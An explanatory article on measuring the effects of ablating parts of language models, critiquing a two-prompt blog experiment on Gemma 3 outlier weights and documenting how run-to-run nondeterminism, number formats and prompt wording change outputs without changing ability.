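# Why one prompt cannot show that a language model is damaged, and how to measure the effect of removing its parts

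## What it means to remove part of a model, and to call it damaged

Ablation is the removal of part of a trained neural network to see how the network behaves without it. The part can be as small as a single number or as large as a whole layer. Researchers ablate language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out what a part does, to make a model cheaper to run, or to remove an unwanted ability. They then have to judge whether the model got worse, and at what. The easiest way is to give the model the same prompt before and after the removal and compare the two answers. How informative this comparison is depends on how a model gets from a prompt to an answer, and on what "worse" means.

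### From a prompt to an answer

GPT, Gemini and Claude are all transformers, the standard design for language models according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025). A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the computation on the longer text for each new token.

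Within a round, the model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each vector as a running sum, called the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from the sum and adds its output back in. A layer does this in two steps. In the attention step, several attention heads work side by side, and each copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. In the second step, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token's vector separately. Each of its units, called neurons, responds to some pattern in the running sum and adds its own vector in proportion to the response. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains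 that the running sum is the only channel between components in different layers.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final sum by one more matrix, the unembedding matrix, and gets a raw score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit. Since the vector is a sum, so is every logit. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write this out. Leaving aside a rescaling step,

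logits = (vector of the last token + outputs of all heads + outputs of all MLPs) × unembedding matrix

A function called softmax turns logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total.

Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in", an example from the practical guide *How to use and interpret activation patching*, and pretend that the vocabulary holds three tokens. Let the logits be 2 for "Rome", 1 for "Italy" and 0 for "the". Softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Now suppose that one attention head had supplied the whole of the 2 for "Rome". Without that head the logits are 0, 1 and 0, and the probabilities 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. (This assumes that no other component reacts. In a real model later components often do, because the sum from which they take their input has changed.)

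The program still has to pick a token. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable one, so this toy model continues with "Rome" before the ablation and with "Italy" after it. Under sampling it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so even the intact model continues with "Italy" about one time in four. Greedy decoding avoids this random variation, but its output changes only when a different token becomes the most probable. If "Rome" falls from 0.51 to 0.49 and "Italy" rises from 0.49 to 0.51, the answer changes although the probabilities have barely moved, whereas a much larger fall in "Rome" from 0.95 to 0.55 leaves the answer the same. Because each new token becomes part of the input, one changed token near the start can also change the rest of the answer.

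### What an ablation takes out

A model contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, which are the same for every prompt, and the model computes the activations from the weights and the prompt in each run. An experimenter can ablate a component by changing its weights, usually to zero, or by overwriting its activations during a run. The component may be a weight, a neuron, an attention head, a layer or a learned feature (a pattern of activations that represents some property of the text). The operation is an ablation only if the rest of the model stays as it was.

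"Removal" is a slightly misleading word. Ferrando and colleagues point out that experimenters replace a component's activation with zero, its average value, or its value on another prompt, and that the choice can affect the result.

The word "ablation" came into AI from biology. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Allen Newell, who named the method after similar studies of living things in a 1975 tutorial on speech-understanding systems. According to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025), Newell pointed out that even the engineers of a complex system may not know how much each part contributes. Removing a part is a practical way to find out.

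Machine-learning papers also use "ablation study" for a different experiment. Researchers leave out one design feature, train the system without it, and report how much worse the result is, mostly to justify including it. A network trained without a part can learn to work without it, which a network that loses the part after training has had no chance to do.

Hütten and colleagues studied DETR, a transformer that finds objects in images. DETR's designers had reported that removing every block of its encoder, the half of the network that first processes the image, before training lowered average precision by only 3.9 percentage points. Partly because of such results, Hütten and colleagues predicted that the encoder's attention would be the least sensitive of the main components they tested. They then set random weights to zero in the trained network, repeating each experiment with 100 random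 selections. Zeroing half the weights in the encoder's attention inputs lowered the score for locating objects by 39 points and the score for classifying them by 29, the largest losses for any of those components. The two studies used different measures, so 3.9 and 39 are not directly comparable, but the incorrect ranking shows that removing a part before training is no substitute for testing its removal from the trained network.

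### Damage is an average

For measurement, a capability is success on a defined kind of task across the range of prompts that pose it. Adding two-digit numbers is a capability, and answering "What is 27 + 48?" is one instance of it. Nobody can run every prompt in the range, so a tester fixes a sample in advance, called the prompt set, to represent the rest. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) likewise treats the questions in a test as draws from a larger, unseen population.

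The damage from an ablation is then

D = average over prompts x of [ s(intact, x) − s(ablated, x) ]

where s(m, x) is the score of model m on prompt x. Under sampling a model can give many answers to the same prompt, so s is itself an average, over all the answers that the model might generate. A positive D means that the ablated model does worse. D can also be zero or negative: when Hütten and colleagues ablated the self-attention of DETR's decoder, the other half of the network, localisation hardly suffered and classification improved slightly.

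A tester who compares one answer from before the ablation with one from after has sampled a single prompt from the outer average and, for that prompt, a single answer from each model's inner average. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time and the ablation has no effect. The chance of a right answer before and a wrong one after is 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, so in about one trial in five the model will appear to have lost an ability it still has. It will appear to have gained one equally often.

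Greedy decoding removes the need for the inner average, because each model then has only one answer per prompt, but the outer average over prompts is still needed. Suppose that, on a set of 1,000 questions, the ablated model fails 50 that the original model got right and gets right 50 that the original failed. Accuracy is unchanged, so D is zero. A tester who happens to try one of the 50 new failures will see a right answer turn into a wrong one on every repetition, but this is not evidence that average accuracy has fallen.

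A prompt set is useful even when the damage seems obvious. If an ablated model prints the same token over and over on one prompt, that is a good reason to suspect severe damage. But the suspicion assumes that models rarely collapse like this on one prompt and work normally on others, and running a few dozen more prompts would test that assumption with little extra work.

Even a set of prompts supports only limited claims. Raji and colleagues discuss this problem as one of construct validity, the fit between a test and the claim that people base on it. Their example is GLUE, a well-known collection of English language tasks. They argue that good results on GLUE show that a model can do those tasks, not that it understands language in general. Similarly, if a model does worse on two-digit addition after a part is removed, researchers have to test more kinds of arithmetic before they can say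 that it can no longer do arithmetic.

### Four ways to keep score

The formula leaves open what s measures. Four quantities turn up again and again.

Accuracy is the share of prompts that the model answers correctly. If the intact model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and the ablated model answers 74, the damage is 6 percentage points. The chance level is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 25% on questions with four options. A model that falls from 80% to 25% has therefore lost all the ability that the test can detect.

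Loss measures how badly the model predicts existing text. For each token in the text, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. In the toy example, if the text continues with "Rome", the loss is −ln 0.665 = 0.41 before the ablation and −ln 0.212 = 1.55 after. Lower loss is better, so s in the damage formula is minus the loss.

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss per token. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The average loss is 1.386 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had spread its probability evenly over four tokens each time. If an ablation cuts the last probability to a quarter of its value, about 0.031, perplexity rises to 6.35.

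KL divergence compares the intact and the ablated model's probabilities for the next token directly, without asking which token is right. For every token it multiplies the intact model's probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and adds up the results. For the Colosseum prompt this gives

0.665 × ln(0.665/0.212) + 0.245 × ln(0.245/0.576) + 0.090 × ln(0.090/0.212) ≈ 0.47

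The divergence would be zero if the predictions were identical. But if an ablation had moved the probabilities the opposite way, towards "Rome", the divergence would still have been about 0.43. It grows with any change, including an improvement, so a large value alone does not show that the model is damaged. These measures can also disagree about the same ablation.

### Four claims in one comparison

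When somebody shows two answers, one from before an ablation and one from after, and says that the ablation broke something, they are usually making several claims at once:

1. The text changed.
2. The model got worse.
3. The model lost a particular capability.
4. The component that the experimenter removed is what carried that capability.

One prompt can establish that the model's output changed. To attribute the change to the ablation, the tester also needs to know that the intact model would have given the same answer a second time, and it may well not have if its outputs are sampled.

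A model has got worse if its scores have fallen. Suppose the intact model says "The Colosseum is in Rome" and the altered one says "The Colosseum is in Italy". Both answers are true, so whether the second counts as an error depends on whether the marking scheme accepts any true location or only "Rome". The tester therefore has to choose the scheme before reading the answers, then apply it to both models over a whole prompt set. To tell a real fall from noise, the tester also has to compare it with how much the intact model's scores vary on their own.

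It is harder to say which capability the model has lost, because even a simple completion draws on several. The activation-patching guide lists some of what the model has to process in the Colosseum prompt: the text is in English, the landmark is the Colosseum, and the sentence states a fact about a location. An ablation that interferes with any of these can change the answer. To show that the model has lost its knowledge of where landmarks are, researchers therefore need to test other landmarks, other wordings and preferably another language, along with tasks unrelated to geography. If scores on the unrelated tasks fall just as far, the model has become worse in general and the claim about landmarks is unfounded. Even if only the landmark scores fall, the model may still have the knowledge, and a different prompt might bring it out.

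The claim about the component uses reasoning from neuroscience. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that when damage to a brain region produces a deficit, researchers take the region to be involved in the behaviour. This is a much weaker claim than saying that the region carries the capability. A lamp, for example, is involved in reading at night, but a person who cannot read when it is off has not lost the ability to read. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) makes the related point that ablation measures how important a component is to the outcome but does not reveal how components act on one another.

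An experimenter can also ablate other components of the same type, number and size. If those ablations do the same harm, the effect is not specific to the chosen component. Ablation tests only whether the model needed the component's activations. The activation-patching guide describes a way to test whether they are sufficient. The experimenter runs the model on a different prompt, say "The Louvre is in", and inserts the activations that the component had on the Colosseum prompt. If the model now answers "Rome", those activations were sufficient to produce that answer in that setting.

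An ablation that leaves the answer unchanged is just as easy to misread, because the component may have no role in producing that answer, or it may normally have one that other parts took over when it was removed. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found that trained networks hold some of their representations in more than one place, which makes them fairly robust to losing one copy. Ferrando and colleagues warn that in language models, later components can compensate for a missing one within the same run.

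## A blog experiment with two prompts, taken apart

*How Critical Are Outliers in Transformer Models*, a blog post by emre570, tests whether a language model depends on its outliers, the few numbers inside it that are far larger than the rest. The post includes the code and the model's answers, so readers can check the experiment line by line.

The program loads a model from Gemma 3, a family of small open models from Google, and copies it. It then sets every weight above 5.0 or below −5.0 in the copy to zero. Each model gets the prompt "Write me a [sic] article about love." and generates up to 40 new tokens.

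Both answers began with "Love is,". The intact model continued in verse, calling love "the purest substance" and ending with "For ever I am surrounded by love." The ablated model added a stray "3," then called love "one of the hardest, most powerful words I've ever heard", and reached the token limit partway through the next sentence. emre570 found the intact model's text imaginative and poetic, and the ablated model's clichéd, with a "clear loss of creativity".

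emre570 then tried a second prompt, "How do I create an array in Python?" The intact model wrote as if it were somebody describing a first attempt at making an array. The ablated model repeated the question until it ran out of tokens. emre570 counted this as a hit and concluded that outliers are "the backbone of creativity, context, and reasoning in LLMs".

emre570 deserves credit for publishing the code and for showing the less convincing pair of answers along with the other. The hunch about outliers is also reasonable. *BERT Busters* describes experiments on BERT, an older language model, in which disabling less than 0.0001% of the weights significantly worsened both its predictions and its results on language tasks. Those weights were unusually large ones in the steps that rescale the model's vectors, and GPT-2 showed a similar effect. A study discussed in a later section tests the idea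 with thousands of control ablations. But the two prompts in the blog post add almost nothing to this evidence.

### What the code removed

The post does not give the number of weights the program set to zero, though one more line of code would have printed it. The number could be in the thousands, or it could be zero, in which case the "ablated" model was an exact copy of the intact one.

It is also unclear which outliers the experiment was about. Before the ablation, emre570 recorded the activations, which are the outputs of the model's layers, on a simple input and found many values above thresholds such as 2.0 or 5.0, mostly in the first six or seven layers. But the ablation applied a threshold of 5.0 to the weights, which are different numbers on a different scale. emre570 cites LLM.int8, Dettmers's method for storing a model's numbers in 8 bits to save memory. In *llm int8 and emergent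 features*, Dettmers (2022) also describes outliers as activations. They are very large values at particular positions in the vectors that pass between layers, and they can appear for up to 75% of the tokens in a text. Ablating them would require overwriting activations while the model runs, which emre570 could have done with the same hooks that recorded them.

Normalisation, the rescaling step that the previous section left aside, may still connect large weights to large activations. Gemma 3 normalises a vector by dividing it by its typical size and then multiplying each entry by a learned factor. In the Gemma 3 code from Hugging Face, the company whose software emre570 used, each factor is one plus a stored weight that starts at zero. A stored weight of 9 therefore multiplies its entry by 10. Setting that weight to zero changes the factor to 1, so the entry shrinks to a tenth of its former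 size but does not disappear. emre570's claim that zeroing an outlier completely removes its influence is therefore true for a weight in an ordinary matrix but not for a normalisation weight, which only returns to a neutral setting. Entries in a trained model's large matrices are usually well below 1, so normalisation weights are the most likely to have passed the threshold of 5.0.

If they did, the damage could have little to do with creativity. Qiu, in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models*, proposes that outliers work with normalisation to rescale all the other values in a vector. If so, removing them would disturb the scale of everything the model computes, which could impair many unrelated abilities at once. Two prompts are not enough to tell this apart from the loss of a store of creativity.

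Nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. The code names the model as "google/gemma-3b", but Google's *gemma-3-270m* model card lists sizes of 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. The second pair of answers also begins with a special start-of-text marker that the published code would have removed, so emre570 must have used a somewhat different program for that comparison, on which most of the argument depends.

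### How an undamaged model could write the same texts

The program sets its random seed to 42 once, then generates the intact model's answer, then the ablated model's. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers the program draws. With sampling, the first answer uses the start of that sequence and the second uses the numbers that follow, so even two identical models would usually produce different texts. Resetting the seed before the second answer would have fixed this, but each text would still be only one of many its model could produce.

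The code does not specify sampling or greedy decoding. According to Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*, the software decodes greedily unless the settings saved with the model specify otherwise, and these settings differ between copies of Gemma 3. tylee4's *generation_config.json*, for a fine-tuned Gemma 3 model, turns sampling on and limits it to the most probable tokens. PAUL1122's *generation_config.json*, for another version, has no such entry, so that model would decode greedily. Unsloth's guide *Gemma 3* (2025) lists the Gemma team's recommended settings, which turn sampling on with the same limits as tylee4's. Sampling was probably on in the blog experiment, but the post does not confirm this.

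This makes the missing count more serious. Under greedy decoding, identical models should choose identical tokens, apart from small numerical effects, so two different answers would at least show that the program had changed something. But the published texts could differ under sampling even if the program had changed nothing.

Some of the supposed signs of damage came from the test itself. emre570 counted incomplete sentences against the ablated model, but the program stops every answer after 40 tokens. The intact model's answer about Python also breaks off, after the words "I have set up".

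An intact base model could also repeat the question, even though this output looks more alarming. The model was probably a base model, since its name in the code lacks the "it" that Google adds to the names of its instruction-tuned versions. A base model has learned to continue text but has not been trained further to answer questions. It might continue a question about Python as a forum post, as the intact model did, or as a list of questions. Once the same question has appeared twice, a third appearance becomes likely, and greedy decoding can then get stuck in a loop. Hugging Face warns that greedy decoding can produce highly repetitive text. In its example, an intact small model completes "I look forward to" with "seeing you all again!" and then prints only line breaks until it reaches the limit.

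The smallest Gemma 3 models are weak even when intact. According to Google's model card, the 270-million-parameter base model scores 29.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, and 52.0% on WinoGrande, whose questions have two. Random guessing would score about 25% and 50%. emre570 used small models to fit an 8-gigabyte graphics card, and mentioned sizes from 270 million parameters upwards. If the experiment used the smallest model, that model had very little ability to lose on tasks like these.

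The number format is another possible cause of strange text. The program loads the model in float16, a 16-bit format whose largest value is 65,504. Google trained Gemma 3 in bfloat16, which also uses 16 bits but covers a far wider range, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* uses bfloat16 to load the 1-billion-parameter base model. As Badri explains in *Extending Bfloat16 Support to GemLite*, Gemma 3's activations often exceed float16's range, and users have reported accuracy problems after converting the model. One user, LBJ6666, described getting the same output over and over in *Regarding the issue of errors in inference when converting to float16*. A Google employee replied that float16's smaller range can lead to repeated or strange output.

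This does not prove that float16 caused the loop in the blog experiment. Both models ran in that format, and LBJ6666 found that the 1-billion-parameter text model worked normally. But a user replying to cbudd's *NaNs when fine-tuning* found that the intact 270-million-parameter instruction-tuned model produced invalid numbers in float16 when given a simple greeting. An ablation that changes the size of activations could also push them over float16's limit or bring them back under it. Repeating the test in bfloat16, which emre570's graphics card supports, would have settled the question.

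Even if the ablation did cause the loop, the experiment doesn't show that the outliers mattered in particular, because emre570 did not zero an equal number of ordinary weights of the same kind as a control. Zeroing those might have had the same effect.

### Judging the answers by eye

emre570 knew which model had written each text before deciding which was better. A reader of the post is in the same position, because the labels "Original Model" and "Subject Model" stand above the answers. This makes it easy to find damage in the text where one expects it.

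If the labels on the two answers about love were swapped, a reader could still find signs of damage in the answer labeled as damaged. That answer would now be the poem, although the prompt asked for an article, and the poem says "I never feel the love" and, in the next line, "It surrounds me". The other text is ordinary prose apart from the stray "3,", and is arguably closer to what the prompt requested. Because the post has no rule for scoring creativity, neither this reading nor the original one is obviously wrong.

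The scoring rule can also change the result of the Python comparison. If an answer earns a point for explaining how to create an array, both models score zero and the measured damage is zero, because the intact model only described somebody's attempt. If an answer loses a point for repeating the prompt, the ablated model scores lower. Either rule is defensible if the tester chooses it before reading the answers.

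*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) compares this kind of inspection to a Rorschach test, in which people see their own expectations in an inkblot. Leavitt and Morcos are writing mainly about pictures of what a network responds to, but the comparison fits generated text just as well. They also warn about "researcher degrees of freedom", the choices about which data to collect, include and measure that can lead an honest researcher towards a favourite conclusion. In the blog experiment, these include which prompts to use and which qualities count as good writing.

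Blinding removes part of the problem. A second person hides the labels and shuffles the two texts, and the judge scores them by a written rule. The tester also needs many pairs, because with a single pair, a judge who is only guessing would identify the ablated model's text half the time.

The word "backbone" makes the conclusion harder to test. Leavitt and Morcos discuss a similar claim, that neurons which respond to particular features are the "foundation" of a network's function. They point out that nobody can say what the world would look like if it were false. Likewise, if an ablated model wrote worse poems but better short stories, nobody could say whether this counted for or against emre570's "backbone of creativity" claim.

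### The arithmetic of one failure

Suppose the Python question is a random draw from all the prompts that matter, and the loop counts as a failure. The ablated model has then failed one trial out of one, an observed failure rate of 100%. We need to know which underlying failure rates could have produced that result.

An exact 95% confidence interval shows which failure rates are compatible with one failure in one trial. It excludes rates so low that there would be less than a 2.5% chance of seeing at least as many failures as were observed, and rates so high that there would be less than a 2.5% chance of seeing at most that many. In a single trial, the chance of a failure is the failure rate *p*, so the lower end of the interval is 2.5%. The upper end is 100%, because a model that always fails would certainly have failed this trial.

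The same method gives these intervals for other results:

| Failures | Prompts | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% to 97.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 1 | 2 | 1.3% to 98.7% |
| 10 | 10 | 69.2% to 100% |
| 30 | 100 | 21.2% to 40.0% |

The intact model belongs in the top row if it passed the Python prompt, and its interval then overlaps almost completely with the ablated model's. The ablated model belongs in the third row if it passed the prompt about love but failed the one about Python, and the interval there is almost exactly as wide.

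Even these intervals make the blog experiment look stronger than it is, because they assume the prompts were chosen at random. A tester who keeps trying prompts will eventually find one that works. emre570 admitted that the first prompt might not convince anyone, then offered the second and called it a "hit".

If an intact model's answers look bad on 30% of prompts (an invented figure) and an ablation has no effect, a tester who tries five separate prompts after the ablation still has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of finding at least one bad-looking answer to publish. With two prompts, the chance is 51%.

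A stricter tester might also require the intact model to do well on the same prompt. If the two models' answers vary independently, each prompt has a 21% chance of giving a good answer before the ablation and a bad one after, as in the previous section. Over five prompts, the chance of at least one such pair is 1 − 0.79⁵, or 69%. The published pair would look like strong evidence, and a reader who never saw the other four pairs couldn't discount it.

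In the post, emre570 shows two prompts but does not say whether there were others. A tester can remove this doubt by listing every prompt tried, including the uninteresting ones, or by settling on the list before generating any answers.

### Chosen examples in published research

Trained researchers also choose their examples. For *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) collected 3,575 papers on interpretable machine learning in genomics, many of which use methods that mark the parts of a DNA sequence that a model's prediction depends on. They used a language model to extract the details of each paper, then checked 100 papers by hand and found 98% agreement.

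Most of the papers presented one to three cases where an explanation matched known biology. Nearly half judged the explanations by looking at them. The papers typically did not report whether their authors had examined other cases or whether any explanations had failed.

To measure what this habit can hide, Zhou and colleagues applied five explanation methods to three genomic models, using more than 88,000 sequences with known protein binding sites. For one protein with a long, clear binding pattern, all five methods did reasonably well on the model whose results are presented in most detail. For two other proteins, the parts of the sequence the methods marked as important almost never overlapped with the true site. Good-looking examples were still easy to find, so a paper showing three successes would look much the same whether its method usually worked or almost always failed.

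Leavitt and Morcos describe a similar problem with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its decision. The maps often look sensible because they trace the outlines of objects. But when Adebayo and colleagues replaced the networks' trained weights with random ones, many of the methods produced nearly the same maps as before. The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which uses no trained network. Nobody could have discovered this by looking only at maps from the intact networks, however many they examined.

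Leavitt and Morcos also describe a case closer to the blogger's claim. Researchers had found a single neuron in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Donnelly and Roegiest later ablated this "sentiment neuron" and found that the network could still detect sentiment almost as well as before. The neuron did track sentiment, but that did not show that the network needed it.

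### What a single example is good for

The loop in the blog post is a good reason to ask whether Gemma 3 models repeat themselves more often after losing their largest weights. Unlike the claim about a backbone, this hypothesis can turn out to be false, because a tester can count the prompts on which each model repeats a line and compare the totals. A later section turns the blogger's claim into a full test.

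One example can also reveal a gross error in the experiment. If the intact model prints nonsense, the tester should check the number format and the settings before ablating anything. If the two models' greedy answers match token for token on several prompts, the program may have found no weights above the threshold. The tester can confirm or rule out such errors with a direct check, such as counting the zeroed weights.

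A single case can refute a claim that allows no exceptions. For example, one changed answer refutes the claim that an ablation never changes a greedy answer, provided the tester has ruled out numerical noise. Claims about damage rarely take this form, because they concern how well a model does on average.

Finally, an example can help readers understand a result that researchers have already measured. Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where an example lies in relation to the others. Suppose an intact model gets stuck in a loop on 40 of 1,000 prompts and the ablated model on 120. A researcher could pick one of the 120 loops at random and print it beside those two numbers. Readers would then see what a loop looks like and how often each model gets stuck in one.

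## How much an undamaged model's answers change by themselves

A before-and-after comparison assumes that the model would give the same answer again if nobody changed it. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested this directly by giving an intact model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. The temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of tokens, was 0, so decoding was effectively greedy. Each answer was 1,000 tokens long.

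The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, where the text gives Feynman's place of birth, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The answers diverged further at later tokens, producing the rest of the 80 versions.

The most common version appeared only 78 times, so two runs picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. If someone tested this model before and after an ablation that had no effect, the text would still differ more than 90% of the time.

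### From a rounding error to a different answer

Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A logit is the result of a very large number of additions like these, so it also depends slightly on their order.

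The order isn't random, because the software chooses it to suit the size of the job. Thinking Machines points out that a GPU (the type of chip that usually runs language models) gives exactly the same result every time it repeats the same matrix multiplication. But a server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how many people are using the server. The same prompt sent twice may therefore get different rounding errors. When the researchers switched to routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

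Most rounding errors have no visible effect, but they matter when two tokens are almost tied. The 16-bit format in which Google trained Gemma 3, bfloat16, is especially coarse. Khan and Kumar (2026) note in *Vega-Fafnir* that it can only represent logits between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125.

Suppose the exact logits of the two leading tokens are 20.07 for "Queens" and 20.05 for "New". If these were the only candidates, their probabilities would be 50.5% and 49.5%. In bfloat16, the first logit rounds up to 20.125 and the second rounds down to 20, so greedy decoding picks "Queens". Now suppose another batch size introduces an error of −0.02 in the first logit and +0.02 in the second before rounding. The logits become 20.05 and 20.07, which round to 20 and 20.125, so greedy decoding picks "New".

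Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, give the exact condition for such a flip. Some rival token must gain more on the leading token than the gap between them:

(change in rival's logit) − (change in leader's logit) > (leader's logit) − (rival's logit)

In the example, the stored logits of the top two tokens were 0.125 apart, and the runner-up gained 0.25. Gaps this small are uncommon. In Khan and Kumar's tests on a small Qwen model, the median gap was 3.12, which makes the leading token about 23 times as probable as the runner-up. They recorded 296 places where two versions of an answer first differed, and the gap was 0.375 or less at all of them.

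After a flip, the two runs are continuing different texts, and they usually drift further apart.

An ablation changes a model's logits, so it can flip a near tie between two tokens just as easily as a rounding error can, even on a machine that gives identical results when a run is repeated. A changed greedy answer therefore shows that the ablation moved some logits, possibly by no more than a change of batch size would have.

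### How often answers change

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs at a time, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 prompts. They looked most closely at DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, more than 90% of its answers in bfloat16 differed somewhere between set-ups. Only 2.2% did in float32, a 32-bit format with much finer rounding. At one point where two runs diverged, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In the other, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

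Du and colleagues kept the GPU, the prompt and the batch size the same and changed only the number format, from bfloat16 to float16. Across six models and three sets of maths and programming tasks, between 49% and 100% of the answers changed. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical answers, so the change of format caused the differences.

Khan and Kumar padded each prompt to a multiple of 64 tokens with filler tokens, which the model ignores. Software often adds such tokens so that prompts of different lengths fit into one batch. The padding changed 102 of 150 answers (68%) within the first 128 new tokens. Running 60 of the prompts a second time without padding changed none of their answers.

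There was no sign that padding made the model less accurate, so when the padded and unpadded answers differ, the padded one is not necessarily wrong. Khan and Kumar compared both versions with a float32 copy of the model. In 5,380 tokens, the unpadded version chose a different token from the copy 34 times, and a padded version did so 29 times.

### Changed words and changed scores

These studies also show how far the scores moved while the words were changing:

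| Test | What varied | Texts that changed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues: reasoning model, MATH500 | GPUs and batch size | over 90% | standard deviation of 1.0 point |
| Du and colleagues: Qwen2.5-3B, school maths problems | number format | 82% | 27% in one format, 28% in the other |
| Khan and Kumar: Qwen3-0.6B, science questions | padding | 83% | 22 of 65 correct with and without padding |

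In the padding test, 53 of the changed answers to science questions named an option both times, and only 2 of those named a different option. Most changes were to the wording of the explanation.

An average can stay steady while many individual results change. In the second row of the table, the model solved 9 of 100 problems only in bfloat16 and 10 only in float16. Those 19 answer flips (changes between right and wrong, in either direction) changed the total by only one. With any one of the 9 as the only test prompt, switching from bfloat16 to float16 would have made an intact model look damaged. Du and colleagues found only 2 flips in 100 with a Llama model that solved 66% of the problems, but two models are too few to show that more accurate models have fewer flips.

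Scores vary more on small tests. The reasoning model's scores in the first row had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a maths competition with only 30 problems, so each problem is worth 3.3 points.

Changing the inference engine, the program that runs a model, can shift the model's score as well as add noise. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical models on one type of GPU with greedy decoding and changed only the engine. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% in the reference engine and 61.9% in Ollama. Of the other four models, three varied by less than half a point and one by about 10. Pape and colleagues attribute part of the variation to differences in the engines' default settings. Running the intact model in one engine and the ablated model in another could therefore produce a drop of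 more than 16 points even if the ablation had no effect.

### Seeds and rewording

When a model samples its answers, the random seed also adds variation, so two answers generated without resetting the seed, as in the blog experiment, are weak evidence of damage. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models with 20 seeds each on three maths tests. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds, with the largest on the two smallest tests.

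Larger tests average out much of this variation. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes three runs of every test with different seeds. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The least stable test had only 100 questions, and its standard deviation averaged 3.1 points.

The variation returns on long tasks, even with greedy decoding. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents, programs that let a model use tools over many steps, ten times each on the same 500 programming tasks. Each agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature 0, one agent built on Qwen3-32B still scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, after which the agent tried different solutions.

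Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change a model's answers more than a new random seed does. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, cites work by Oh and Demberg in which details such as option labels or the order of definitions could change a model's answers more than 70% of the time.

Some of this sensitivity comes from how the answers are scored. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) reports a test of seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of each prompt. Much of the variation came from rigid scoring rules, which often rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. When another language model scored the answers by their meaning, the variation fell substantially. A rigid rule can therefore make a model seem to have lost an ability when only its wording has changed.

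Rewording questions can also change which ones a model gets right without changing its total score. Before any intervention, Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked small models 20 questions that take two steps to answer, such as going from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to the villain, Scar. Gemma 3 1B got 11 right in each of two phrasings, but only 9 right in both. Two questions went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, so a fifth of the results changed.

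### Comparing the intact model with itself

The remedy is a self-comparison: before judging an ablation, the tester measures how much the intact model's results change without one.

The first step is to run the undamaged model again with nothing changed. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, call this an "identity control" and insist on it, because without it nobody can distinguish the effect of the change under study from ordinary variation between runs. With greedy decoding on the tester's own machine, the two outputs should match token for token. If they don't, something the tester hasn't noticed is varying.

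Answers that match perfectly in one test can still change under other conditions. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that, for one small model, running a text in a batch of 8 instead of alone changed the gap between the two leading tokens at 54% of positions when the texts were 256 tokens long. With texts of 512 tokens, the gap did not change at any position, because the software happened to add numbers in the same order for both batch sizes. A tester who tried only 512 tokens would have missed the effect.

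So the intact model should also run under several conditions that ought not to matter:

- at least two batch sizes, with and without padding;
- a second number format, if the model works normally in it;
- different seeds, if the test uses sampling;
- lightly reworded prompts.

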